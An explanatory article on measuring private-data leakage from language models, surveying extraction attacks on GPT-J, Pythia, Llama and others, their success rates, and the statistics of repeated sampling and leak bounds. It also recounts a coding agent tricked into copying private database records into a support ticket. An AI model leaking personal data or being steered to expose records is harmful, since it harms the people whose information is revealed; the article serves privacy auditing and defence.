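# Testing whether a language model's privacy protections survive red-teaming

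## What counts as a privacy leak, and how is a model tested for one?

A privacy leak occurs when a language model's output gives someone information they were not supposed to get. The information can come from the text the model was trained on, much of it from the public web, which includes people's names, addresses and passwords. It can also come from text that the model's operator and users supply while it is in use, such as instructions, uploaded files, emails and database records. Privacy red-teaming means causing such leaks on purpose to measure how easily they happen.

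The tester tries to recover a specific item, called the secret, by sending the model probes, each of which is a query or a scripted conversation. A secret can come from the training data or from the current context, which is all the text the model has as input while it answers. *Privacy Checklist* (2024) divides the research the same way, with hidden system prompts (the text an operator places before a conversation) as an example of a secret in the context.

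The plainest example for training data comes from *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), in which Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues got OpenAI's GPT-2 to output one person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. These details were already online as contact information for a software project. The objection was that the model would repeat them to anyone, outside the setting they were meant for. A "secret" in these tests can therefore be public information.

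*Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) describes an incident involving Supabase, a database service. A coding agent (a model that can act through software tools) had wide access to a database. A malicious user tricked it into reading private records it had not been trained on and writing them into a support ticket, which in effect exposed the whole database.

Mireshghallah and Li think that researchers have their priorities wrong. In their survey of 1,322 papers, 48.4% dealt with leakage of training data and 2.0% with agents. They consider the danger of word-for-word leakage from pre-training overstated, especially for text that appeared fewer than four times. They accept that the danger is real for fine-tuning, the later training on smaller and often more personal data. They cite the GPT-2 study for the point about rare text, but it supports that point poorly because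 it recovered contact details that appeared in only one training document, although possibly several times within it.

### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

The modern extraction test began with the GPT-2 study. The study is now dated, since the largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Carlini and colleagues started the model off in three different ways and generated 200,000 passages each way. They ranked each set separately by six scores meant to pick out memorised text, and inspected 100 high-ranking passages for each of the 18 combinations. OpenAI checked these 1,800 passages against the training data and found that 604 were memorised. Of those, 32 contained contact details, and in 16 of these the details belonged to private individuals.

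*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) uses "memorisation" to mean that a model gives a particular training sequence unusually high probability, a sign that its weights encode information about the sequence. Extraction, a narrower term, means getting the model to reproduce the memorised sequence in its output. A model can memorise a passage that no known prompt reliably extracts.

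Carlini and colleagues formally defined a string $s$ as extractable if some prefix $c$ makes $s$ the model's most likely continuation of that length. The string is "$k$-eidetic memorised" if it is extractable and occurs in at most $k$ training documents, so cases with a small $k$ are more worrying. Researchers still worked from this definition at the end of 2025, for instance in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*. A known flaw is that any string counts as extractable, even one the model never saw, if the prompt contains it and asks the model to repeat it. Carlini and colleagues avoided this problem by using only short prefixes. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) instead defines extractable data as what an adversary can efficiently obtain by querying the model, without knowing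 the training set beforehand.

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and only wants to determine whether it was in the training data. The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that this requires knowing the target in advance, whereas extraction retrieves the information directly. Attackers often combine the two. The GPT-2 study did so with its six ranking scores, which applied membership inference to the model's own output.

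*Rethinking the Role of Verbatim Memorization in LLM Privacy* reports that when models were fine-tuned on invented biographies and then trained for chat, better verbatim memorisation did not necessarily lead to more leakage in conversation. A privacy test therefore has to measure the private information that appears in a model's output.

### The usual protections

Six protections turn up again and again.

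- Deduplication removes repeated copies of a text before training; OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* gives as a reason that this makes the model less likely to learn about private individuals.
- Differentially private training limits how much any one record can change the resulting model, and *VaultGemma* (2025) reports no detected memorisation in a language model trained that way from the start.
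- Unlearning changes a finished model so that it behaves as if its developer had left certain data out.
- Refusal training teaches a model to decline; OpenAI's *Consumer privacy* names requests for real people's addresses and contact information.
- Output filters inspect the text after the model has produced it and block what should not reach the user.
- Confidentiality instructions are lines in the system prompt that tell the model to keep something to itself.

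Deduplication, private training and unlearning apply only to training data, so they don't protect a customer record that an agent has just opened. Refusal training and filters leave memorised data in the model and are meant to keep it out of the output.

*TRAP* (2026), a benchmark for secrets in the context, proves that instructions and tuning can never reduce the probability of a leak to zero. The function that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities gives every token some positive chance, so over enough attempts a leak becomes nearly certain. The proof is valid, but it also applies to a secret the model has never seen, so the size of the probability matters more than the fact that it is above zero. Cooper and colleagues calculate that a passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$ per attempt would need about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts for a 95% chance of appearing at least once,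 which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand queries a second.

### The parts of a test

A tester needs secrets whose true values are known, so that a recovered email address can be told apart from an invented one. Some testers use models with a public training corpus. Others plant an artificial secret, called a canary, in the training data, or write a secret into the context. The secrets must also be hard to guess. In *PII-Scope*, Nakka, Frikha and colleagues (2024) examined a widely used set of 3,333 names and email addresses from the Enron corpus, the published emails of a failed energy company. The addresses shared only 404 domains, the 30 most common domains covered almost 45% of the people, and the part before the @ often followed a predictable pattern. An attacker who had seen a few examples could therefore guess many of the addresses. Nakka and colleagues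 cut the set down to 372 people, each with a different domain.

A threat model describes what the attacker knows, what they can access and what resources they have. Nakka and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's access to the model and knowledge of the training data. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, while a white-box attacker also has its weights and internal values. The attacker's knowledge of the training data may be the text that preceded the secret, the same kind of text for other people, or other people's names and addresses. The outputs available to a black-box attacker vary. Carlini and colleagues allowed their attacker to see the probability of any sequence, while Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, worked with commercial services that returned text but no probabilities.

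The tester then chooses the prompts and the decoding method, which is the rule for turning the model's probabilities into text. The standard test for leaks of training data takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it produces the other 50. Google's first report on its Gemma models, *Gemma* (2024), used this test on 10,000 documents from each corpus. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, so repeating a prompt gives the same result. Sampling picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt may reveal the secret in one attempt out of fifty.

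A test therefore also needs a query budget, the number of responses the attacker may collect for each secret. A budget above one is pointless with greedy decoding and one fixed prompt, but when responses are sampled, a leakage figure is hard to interpret unless the budget is reported.

A judge, which can be a rule or another model, decides whether a response reveals the secret. *TRAP* counts a leak as soon as any sensitive token appears, while the Gemma test required an exact match of 50 tokens. The choice of criterion can affect the result more than the choice of model. In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the rate of approximate memorisation was on average roughly 24 times the rate of exact memorisation. Even approximate matching misses paraphrases. In the workshop talk *A False Sense of Privacy*, Mireshghallah argued that tests built only around verbatim copying are misleading, because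 a reader can still infer someone's identity from a text after the names are removed.

The last step is to combine many verdicts into one number, usually an average. An average can hide a severe leak that affects only a few people. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) illustrates this with a deliberately absurd "defence" that reveals whether one particular person was in the training data and protects everybody else perfectly. Under a standard population-wide evaluation, an attacker's measured advantage is at most one divided by the number of records, so adding more people makes the defence look more private while that one person remains just as exposed. The paper's experiments used image classifiers, but the same arithmetic applies to any average.

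### Measured leakage and worst-case leakage

With these parts in place, a leakage figure has an exact meaning. Let $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be the secrets, and let $A$ be an attack, with its prompts, decoding, budget and way of reading the responses all specified. Measured leakage is the share of secrets that $A$ recovers:

$$L(A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[A \text{ recovers } s_i]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the attack recovers that secret and 0 otherwise. If decoding is random, the result varies between runs, so the tester estimates an expected value.

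A developer who wants to know whether a model is safe to release cares about something else, namely how much the best attacker could get. If $T$ is the set of all attacks that the threat model allows, worst-case leakage is

$$L^{*}(T) = \sup_{A \in T} L(A)$$

The supremum is the smallest number that no allowed attack exceeds. "Worst case" here means the worst attack, but the supremum is still an average over secrets, so Aerni and colleagues' complaint about the worst-off person applies to it too.

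Any attack run within the threat model belongs to $T$, so $L(A) \le L^{*}(T)$, and every measured figure is a lower bound on the worst case. Suppose a tester has 200 secrets, and a simple attack recovers 6 of them (3%) while a better attack recovers 20 (10%). The worst case is then at least 10%, and the earlier 3% was true but uninformative. If neither attack had recovered anything, the tester would have learnt only that the worst case is at least zero, which is true of any model.

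The bound holds only if the reported leaks are real. If the judge wrongly accepted 5 of those 20 recoveries, the attack supports a bound of 7.5%. Such errors are common with short secrets. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2, a 32-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia passages and found that it correctly completed 7.54% of those in its training data when the target was only 10 tokens long. It also completed 1.84% of passages from after its training cutoff, which it cannot have memorised. About a quarter of the apparent extraction rate was therefore not evidence of memorisation. Passages like these, which are comparable to the secrets but which the model never saw, are called decoys. Subtracting their rate leaves 5.7 percentage points, which Cooper and colleagues treat as a lower bound on what the model has memorised.

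A genuine recovery of private data proves a leak, but a failed attack shows only that this particular attack failed. *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) uses the label "non-detection" when an attack works as intended but finds nothing. That result places no upper limit on what a stronger observer might recover. The paper studies models split between a user's device and a server, but the same reasoning applies more generally. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, which found no personal information in memorised outputs, likewise describes the rate as "below our detection thresholds" rather than zero.

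The first Gemma report was less careful and called its 50-token test a reasonable upper bound on memorisation. A true upper bound needs an argument that covers every attack the threat model allows. The test does give the model the exact text that preceded the target, which few real attackers have, but it uses a single prompt and counts only exact matches. The same report found roughly 50% more memorised text when it accepted approximate matches. If the threat model allows many prompts, repeated sampling or a looser criterion for a match, some attacks could exceed the test's figure.

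A failed strong attack is still better evidence of privacy than a failed weak one. For example, finding no trace of the secret in a thousand responses is stronger evidence than finding none in the first ten, because the thousand include those ten.

### What makes an attack strong

Elicitation strength means everything an attacker brings to a test. It has five components, and a test can give the attacker a lot of one and little of the others.

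Knowledge is what the attacker has before the first query, which can range from just a name to the exact text that preceded the secret in training. Repetition is the number of responses the attacker collects. Nakka and colleagues found that single-query attacks badly underestimate leakage. On the pre-trained models they tested, repeated and more varied querying raised the extraction rate of personal details by up to five times. Search is an automated procedure that proposes prompts, scores the responses and uses the scores to propose better prompts. Access is how much of the model the attacker can see, from only the text it produces, to its output probabilities, to its weights. An attacker with the weights can train a "soft prompt", a string of numbers fed to the model in place of words. Nakka and colleagues describe one such attack that learns from the names and addresses of only 64 people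 other than the target.

The fifth component, reading the outputs, is easy to overlook because it doesn't change the queries. The GPT-2 study isolates its effect. From a collection of 200,000 passages, Carlini and colleagues picked 100 to inspect based on the probability the model assigned them, and 9 were memorised training text. They picked another 100 from the same collection by comparing that probability with how well an ordinary file-compression program could shrink the passage, which filters out text that is merely repetitive, and 59 were memorised. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), which studies secrets in the context, eight models refused all 160 direct requests for a hidden number. The attack instead trains a decoder to infer the number from the models' answers to ordinary tasks.

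## How much does the result depend on the prompt and on what the attacker knows?

The effects of prompt wording and of the attacker's knowledge are easiest to see when several attacks target the same people in the same model. Nakka and colleagues compared attacks this way, mainly on GPT-J 6B, an open model from 2021 with six billion parameters. They repeated much of the work on Pythia 6.9B, a similar model. Both models were trained on the Pile, a public text collection that includes the Enron emails, so the testers knew that the addresses they wanted had been in the training data.

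### Why the test set had to shrink

The shared email domains in the original Enron set make the results unreliable for any attack that shows the model examples. Hotmail alone accounted for 288 of the 3,333 people. If a tester picks 64 people at random to serve as the attacker's examples, the chance that at least one has a Hotmail address is about 99.7%. When the target also uses Hotmail, the model can copy the domain from the prompt and guess the rest, and the tester records a leak even though the model may have memorized nothing about that person. A real attacker usually has no example from the target's domain. Shared domains also distort comparisons between attacks, because they favour those that use examples.

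From their reduced set of 372 people, Nakka and colleagues gave the attacker 64 as background knowledge and tested the attacks on the other 308. Each recovered address therefore adds about 0.3 percentage points to an attack's success rate, and the smallest rates in the study reflect successful attacks on only a few people.

### Five attacks, from a bare name to the target's own record

In the template attack, the attacker needs to know only the target's name, which they insert into a fixed phrase for the model to continue. Nakka and colleagues tried four phrases with greedy decoding. An ordinary sentence recovered 1.3% of the addresses (four people), a form with fields for name and email 0.3% (one), a fragment of an email header 1.0% (three), and a longer header of the kind that precedes a quoted message 3.9% (twelve). They attribute the longer header's success to its layout, which occurs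 throughout the Enron emails.

In the in-context attack, an attacker who also knows some other people's addresses places those name-and-address pairs before the question, as a pattern for the model to follow. Two well-chosen pairs raised the form-like template's success rate from 0.3% to about 7.8%, or from one person to 24, and 32 pairs did no better. The choice of pairs mattered more than their number. When Nakka and colleagues drew 21 random selections at each size, the rates varied widely. Made-up names worked nearly as well as real pairs when the domains were real, but noticeably worse when the domains were also made up. Since no target shared a domain with the examples, the real domains probably helped by steering the model towards the Enron emails in general.

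PII-Compass, an earlier attack by some of the same researchers, requires a passage of training text that preceded another person's address. The attacker puts this passage in front of the template. Switching between the 64 available passages changed the extraction rate by as much as 8 percentage points. The best passage gave 8.8%, while a poor one could do worse than the template alone. Varying the passage's length between 25 and 100 tokens made little difference. A relevant five-token string raised the best template's extraction rate from 3.9% to 6.8%, but a very similar string of the same length raised it only to 5.5%. Imitation Enron emails written by GPT-3.5 were much less effective than real ones.

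In the soft-prompt attack, an attacker with the model's weights trains the string of numbers on the 64 known addresses, then puts it before the template when asking about other people. Results depended on the string's length, the number of training passes and the starting text. The best starting text, a run of unrelated words, reached 8.4%. Nakka and colleagues say they cannot explain why. They also report the best of 20 training passes, which slightly overstates the attack's success because an attacker without the answers would not know which pass to choose. Even so, the best soft prompts did about as well with one query as plain examples, which need no access to the weights.

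The true-prefix attack gives the model the text that preceded the target's address in the training data. The attack works much better with more of this text. Nakka and colleagues recovered 1.0% of addresses with 5 tokens, 8.1% with 25, 13.0% with 50, 19.8% with 100 and 21.4% with 150.

Some of that increase may occur because a longer prefix is more likely to contain clues that help the model guess the address. The paper's example of a true prefix ends with an email signature that includes the person's employer, and an illustration elsewhere in the paper shows an address for him at a domain made from the employer's name. A model could work out such an address without having memorised it.

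### More queries, and learning from earlier successes

Nakka and colleagues then let each attack collect many responses per person and counted a success if any response contained the right address. The first two columns of rates are for the original GPT-J, and the last is for a version they had fine-tuned on the Enron emails and attacked with the same query budgets.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Best single query | Many queries (budget) | Fine-tuned model, many queries |
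|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Target's name | 2.6% | 14.0% (256) | 58.1% |
| In-context | Name, other people's addresses | 8.1% | 23.4% (440) | 60.4% |
| PII-Compass | Name, training text about other people | 8.8% | 28.9% (768) | 62.3% |
| Soft prompt | Name, other people's addresses, model weights | 8.1% | 21.7% (164) | 53.6% |
| True prefix | Training text before the target's address | 15.6% | 39.0% (256) | 73.1% |

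The study's headline fivefold rise is for the template attack, which went from 2.6% to 14.0%, or from 8 people to 43. The starting figure is somewhat low because it comes from a single sampled response. Greedy decoding with the best template recovered 3.9%, and the rise from that figure is about 3.6-fold. The true-prefix attack's starting figure in the table is lower than its greedy result of 21.4% for the same reason.

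The 256 template queries consisted of 64 samples from each of the four templates. The long header alone recovered 12.3% with its 64 samples, and the other 192 queries added only five people. The form-like template did worst, recovering only two people (0.6%) with 64 samples, while a single greedy response to the best template found twelve. A tester who used only the form-like template could have increased the number of queries 64-fold and still concluded that the model was nearly private.

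The table doesn't reliably show which attack is best, because the budgets differ and each attack's success can depend heavily on its settings. Nakka and colleagues warn against direct comparisons for this reason. They also report two figures for the true-prefix attack with 256 queries, 39.0% in one table and 33.6% in another. The higher figure is more plausible, because 64 samples with the longest prefix had already recovered 36.0%.

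These rates also overstate what an attacker would know. After 256 queries, the attacker may have dozens of candidate addresses for one person and still has to rank them or check them by hand.

An attacker who can check whether a recovered address is correct, for example by sending an email, can use the correct ones to improve the next attempt. Nakka and colleagues tested this with the soft-prompt attack by adding the recovered addresses to the 64 known ones after each round and training the soft prompt again. Over ten rounds, the average recovery rate rose from 3.95% to 8.27% with the weakest template and from 7.25% to 10.5% with the strongest. Most of the gain came in the first five rounds.

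Recovering phone numbers depends far more on what the attacker knows, presumably because a number has no connection with its owner's name. Among 436 people, 256 template queries recovered two numbers (0.5%), while the true-prefix attack recovered 51 (11.7%) with the same number of queries. A test that supplied only names would have missed nearly all of the numbers that the true-prefix attack recovered.

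### Fine-tuned and scrubbed models

Nakka and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J for two more passes over the Enron emails. A single template query then recovered between 13% and 26.6% of email addresses, depending on the template, compared with at most 3.9% before fine-tuning. After 256 queries, the template attack recovered 58.1% and the true-prefix attack 73.1%. Pythia showed the same pattern at lower rates, 46.4% and 61.0% respectively.

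The attacker's knowledge mattered less once the model had memorised the emails more strongly. The true-prefix attack recovered 2.8 times as many email addresses as the template attack on the original GPT-J, but 1.3 times as many on the fine-tuned version. For phone numbers, the gap stayed wide even after fine-tuning, with the true-prefix attack recovering 62.3% and the template attack 11.2%.

This experiment concerns secrets in the fine-tuning data, but fine-tuning may also make a model leak personal details it memorised during pre-training. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites 2024 work by Chen and colleagues in which access to a model's fine-tuning service increased this kind of leakage. A threat model would therefore also need to specify whether the attacker can fine-tune the model.

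A developer can try to prevent extraction by scrubbing, which means using a tool to find and remove personal details from the training text. Nakka and colleagues compared two versions of LLaMA-7B, one fine-tuned on the original Enron emails and one on a scrubbed copy. With a single template query, scrubbing cut the extraction rate from 10.7% to 3.5%, a 67% reduction. With 256 template queries, it cut the rate from 30.2% to 17.2%, a 43% reduction. With 768 PII-Compass queries, it cut the rate from 44.1% to 31.2%, a reduction of only 29%.

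Scrubbing helped against all three attacks, but it looked more than twice as effective against a weak attack as against a strong one. The remaining leakage could come from details the tool missed, emails the model had seen during pre-training, or correct guesses. The extraction rates alone are not enough to tell these sources apart.

### Benchmarks that use a few fixed templates

The benchmarks DecodingTrust (2023) and TrustLLM (2024) grade language models on many aspects of trustworthiness, including privacy. According to Nakka and colleagues, the benchmarks' tests for leaked personal details cover only a few scenarios from the 2022 study that introduced the 3,333-person set, and they rely on the same four templates.

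The GPT-J results suggest that a low score on such a test is weak evidence of privacy. Two of the templates that most resemble what an ordinary person would type, the sentence and the form, recovered data for four and one of 308 people, respectively. The true-prefix attack with 256 queries recovered data for 120 of them from the same model. A 1% score on a benchmark reflects how well its templates fit the model's training data at least as much as it reflects the model's privacy.

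A test that underestimates leakage may not do so equally for every model, so it may also rank models wrongly. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) tried three styles of prompt on seven older models trained on the Pile. For each run they sent 5,000 prompts and counted how many different real Enron addresses came out. Given a blank email header, Pythia-1.4B produced 263 addresses on average and GPT-Neo-1.3B, a model of similar size, produced 172. Given sentences that led up to an email address, Pythia produced 18 and GPT-Neo 27. That reversal is small enough to be chance, but Pythia's large lead was gone, and a benchmark built only on those sentences would have missed it.

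A fixed-template benchmark would be more informative if it reported each template's result separately and included at least one template laid out like the training data. The tester should choose the strongest template using one group of people and measure leakage on another, because using the same group for both inflates the result.

### A realistic attacker and an auditor

The usual objection to the highest figures is that nobody could mount the attack behind them, and for most people in a training set this is fair. Someone who has the exact text leading up to an email address normally has the address too. Nakka and colleagues accept that this true-prefix attack is unrealistic in practice, and Makhlouf and colleagues likewise say that a real adversary rarely has such text. An attacker could have the text without the address if a document's contact details were blacked out, or if the owner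 of a web page deleted them after a developer had collected the page for training.

The objection to using true prefixes is much weaker for an auditor, who tests the model on behalf of its developer or a regulator. The developer already has the training data, so true prefixes are readily available. The auditor also has a different goal, which is to measure how much private information the model could reveal under favourable conditions. For GPT-J and the 308 people, a reasonable estimate is 14.0% for a stranger who knows only names and can make 256 queries. A reasonable upper estimate is 39.0%. Both estimates are useful as long as the threat model is stated next to the number. An attacker who knows some colleagues' addresses falls in between, at 23.4% with 440 queries.

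The true-prefix attack does not give an upper bound on leakage, although Nakka and colleagues treat it as one. In their results, a single greedy query with the longest true prefix recovered 21.4% of addresses, while PII-Compass, which uses no text about the target, recovered 28.9% with 768 queries. An auditor who ran the true-prefix attack once per person would therefore report less leakage than an attacker who knew less but made more queries could achieve.

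More knowledge does not always produce more leakage, even at equal budgets. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) varies what the attacker knows about a person beyond their name, and notes that the settings with partial knowledge have no strict order of strength. In the experiment by Makhlouf and colleagues, the blank header recovered 374 addresses per run from GPT-J, and the first twelve words of real training emails recovered 413, a difference within the noise. On Pythia-1.4B the blank header did better, with 263 against 184. This doesn't conflict with the finding that a true prefix is powerful against a chosen person, because these attackers would accept anybody's address and the twelve words may have been far from the address in the email. Since attackers who know less can sometimes recover more, an auditor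 should run the weaker attacks too and count a person as exposed if any attack succeeds.

### Newer models

GPT-J and Pythia are several generations old, and Nakka and colleagues tested only base models, which have not been trained to hold a conversation or refuse requests. Two studies from October 2026 repeat parts of this work on models from 2024, which are also no longer new.

In *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*, Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) ran something close to a template attack on Meta's Llama 3.2. They asked for the birthdays, email addresses and home addresses of 28 public figures, using ten prompts that another model had written. Llama gave a precise birthday every time, a consistent email address in 58% of cases and a consistent home address in 54%. Consistency is weak evidence of a leak, since a model can repeat the same wrong address. Public figures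 are also much easier targets than the private correspondents in the Enron emails.

*Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (Nazare, Profico and colleagues, 2026) gives the true-prefix attack a firmer test. The researchers took web pages from the Pile and gave each model the 200 tokens before an email address, phone number or Twitter handle. With one greedy response for each of 4,695 email addresses, GPT-J recovered 15.5%, while Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 each recovered 7.0%. For phone numbers, the rates were 16.5%, 12.9% and 9.5%, respectively. GPT-J certainly trained on these pages, but neither Meta nor Alibaba has confirmed using them, so the newer models' rates may be lower because some of these details were never in their training data, rather than because the models protect them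 better.

Nazare and colleagues also tested attackers who lack the exact wording. When the text before each secret was paraphrased in English, keeping the topic and general meaning, the number of email addresses and Twitter handles recovered fell to between a quarter and a third of the original figure. Faithful translations into French, Italian, Spanish and German reduced recovery less in the Llama and Qwen models, and the larger Llama still leaked more than half as many email addresses as it had in English. The researchers conclude that memorised details can be reached from another language. But a close translation keeps names and other clues, so some of the recovered details may be correct guesses. An attacker who remembers only the gist of a document is much weaker than one who has the text, and a true-prefix result is a poor guide to what that attacker could recover.

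## What changes when the same question is asked many times?

Repeating a prompt helps an attacker only when the model samples its answers. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) states formally that, without randomness, a prompt's leak probability is either 0 or 1. With sampling, it can also fall between them.

### How a greedy answer can hide a secret

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B. In the standard 50-token test on one training passage, greedy decoding got the first 36 target tokens right. The correct 37th token was only the second most likely, so greedy decoding picked another, and the rest of the output drifted away from the passage. If it had picked the correct token there, each remaining correct token would have been the most likely one.

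Sampling sometimes picks the second most likely token. With sampling, Pythia had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage, so an attacker would need about six tries on average. A test based on one greedy response would have recorded no leak. The training passage was more likely overall than the greedy output, which can happen because choosing the most likely token at each step doesn't always produce the most likely passage.

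### The chance of a leak in n tries

Let $q$ be the probability that a single response reveals the secret. If the responses are independent, all $n$ of them miss with probability $(1-q)^n$, so the chance of at least one leak is

$$P(n) = 1-(1-q)^n$$

Hayes and colleagues call a training passage $(n, p)$-discoverably extractable if this chance is at least $p$ when the prompt is the text that preceded the passage. Solving for the number of tries gives

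$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-q)}$$

If each try has a probability $q = 0.001$ of revealing a secret, an attacker needs 693 tries for a 50% chance of seeing it and 2,302 tries for a 90% chance. A tester who stops after ten tries has a 99% chance of missing it.

The tester can find $q$ for an exact passage without collecting thousands of responses. The value is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each successive token, and a single pass over the passage yields all of them. Hayes and colleagues checked this shortcut on 250 Wikipedia passages by also generating 1,000 responses, and the two methods agreed. The shortcut requires access to the model's probabilities, which a black-box tester may not have. The measure has since appeared in *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a framework for privacy audits, and *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends it to models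 that don't write from left to right.

Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of 10,000 Enron email passages from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% from Pythia 12B. With sampling and unlimited attempts, the rates levelled off at 9.04% and 16.07%. Hayes and colleagues call these worst-case rates, but they cover only one prompt per passage and one decoding rule. That rule was top-$k$ sampling, which limited each choice to the 40 likeliest tokens. A passage that needs a token ranked 41st or lower will never appear, however often the attacker asks. The proof in *TRAP* that any leak becomes nearly certain over enough attempts doesn't apply to a system that cuts off unlikely tokens.

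Greedy decoding can also overstate how much a model leaks to an attacker with few tries. If a passage counts only when it has at least a 50% chance of appearing, sampling needed more than 17 tries on Pythia 2.8B to match the greedy rate. At a required chance of 99.9%, it needed more than 169, while at 10% a handful of tries exceeded the greedy rate. Hayes and colleagues don't recommend values for the number of tries $n$ or the required chance $p$, since a developer might tolerate a 10% chance of leaking a stock phrase but not a phone number. *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) counts a passage once the number of responses reaches $1/q$, where $q$ is the chance that a single response produces it. By that measure, sampling overtook greedy decoding after 3 to 81 responses, depending on the sampling method.

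The greedy test can also rank models in the wrong order. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy extraction rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but GPT-Neo had the higher rate under sampling at every budget Hayes and colleagues compared. A developer who chose the model with the lower greedy rate would have picked GPT-Neo, which leaks more when users can repeat a question.

Asking the same question many times also creates more chances for false alarms. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) finds this problem in a study that pooled five-word matches from 100 responses per excerpt.

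An attacker may also change the prompt after each failure, so the attempts are no longer independent. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) proves that the formula still gives an upper bound. If the best possible single attempt succeeds with probability $p^*$, and earlier results cannot raise any attempt's chance above $p^*$, then the probability that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is at most $1-(1-p^*)^n$. An attacker who knows the best prompt reaches this bound by repeating it. But $p^*$ is the maximum over every prompt the attacker could use, so a tester who has measured $q$ for one prompt knows only that $p^*$ is at least $q$.

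### Why an average misleads

The formula applies to one secret at a time. Suppose a model holds 1,000 secrets, of which 10 have $q = 0.1$ and the other 990 have $q = 0$. The average is 0.001. With that average, the formula predicts that 100 tries per secret will expose 9.5% of them. But the 10 vulnerable secrets will almost certainly all leak and the rest never will, so the true figure is about 1%.

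Now suppose a second model in which all 1,000 secrets have $q = 0.001$. A test with one response per secret would find one leak on average in either model. After 2,302 tries per secret, the first model would still have leaked 1% of its secrets and the second about 90%. The single-response test can't tell the two models apart. It also has a 35% chance of finding no leak in the first model, even though modest repetition would expose ten people's data.

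Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observed this effect in jailbreaking, getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. They sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 decoding settings and collected 49 responses to each request in each setting. The average success rate per response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But raising the temperature, which spreads probability more evenly over the possible tokens, increased the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses. It lowered the success probability for many requests and raised it from practically zero to a small value for others. This left the average almost unchanged, but even a small probability per response gave those other requests a larger chance of at least one success over 49 responses.

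The same paper criticises an earlier comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%. The first figure effectively counted a success if any of 392 responses complied, while the second came from a single response per request. If each response has a 1% chance of complying, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will. The gap could therefore come largely from the number of tries, and so could a gap between two privacy attacks compared this way.

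### What zero leaks can show

Suppose a tester sends one prompt 300 times and sees no leak. The natural estimate of $q$ is zero, but a small positive $q$ could easily have produced the same result. The usual 95% upper bound is the value at which 300 misses in a row would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-q)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.01$$

For any run of $n$ responses without a leak, the upper bound on the leak rate is about $3/n$. The result therefore supports a claim that the prompt leaks in no more than about 1% of responses. A secret that leaks at that rate would still have a more than 99.99% chance of leaking within 1,000 tries, so the result doesn't show that the secret is safe from repetition. To show with the same confidence that an attacker with 1,000 tries has at most a 1% chance of success, the tester would need about 298,000 responses without a leak.

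The same calculation can help plan a test. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) calculates that when $q$ is 1%, a test needs about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak. Estimating $q$ reliably takes far more, about 100,000 samples per passage when $q$ is 0.1%.

The bound applies only to the prompt, decoding settings and judge that the tester used. It also holds only if the tries are independent. If a service stores its first answer and returns it 299 more times, the 300 answers count as one try.

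If a tester tries each of 1,000 secrets 300 times and sees no leak, the 1% bound holds for any one secret chosen in advance. For a 95% guarantee that covers all 1,000 at once, a standard correction raises the bound to about 3.2%. Trying 300 secrets once each gives a still weaker guarantee, because it limits only the average $q$, and a few secrets could have a much higher $q$.

### Leak@k and unlearned models

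Developers often test unlearning with greedy decoding, which can make a method look successful when the secret is merely no longer the model's most likely answer. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) measured leakage when the attacker samples responses instead. Their metric, leak@$k$, is the expected leakage score of the most revealing of $k$ responses. If each response is scored only as leaking or not, this is the probability that at least one of the $k$ leaks.

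One could estimate it by collecting $k$ responses and keeping the worst, but the result would vary a lot between runs. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead collected $N = 200$ responses per question and counted the number that leaked, $c$. Their estimate is the share of all possible groups of $k$ responses that contain at least one leak:

$$\widehat{\text{leak@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-c}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

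A single leak in the 200 tries gives an estimate of 64% at $k = 128$. No leaks gives an estimate of zero at every $k$, which is too reassuring for an individual question because, by the reasoning above, 200 tries without a leak are still compatible with an 85% chance of a leak in 128 tries.

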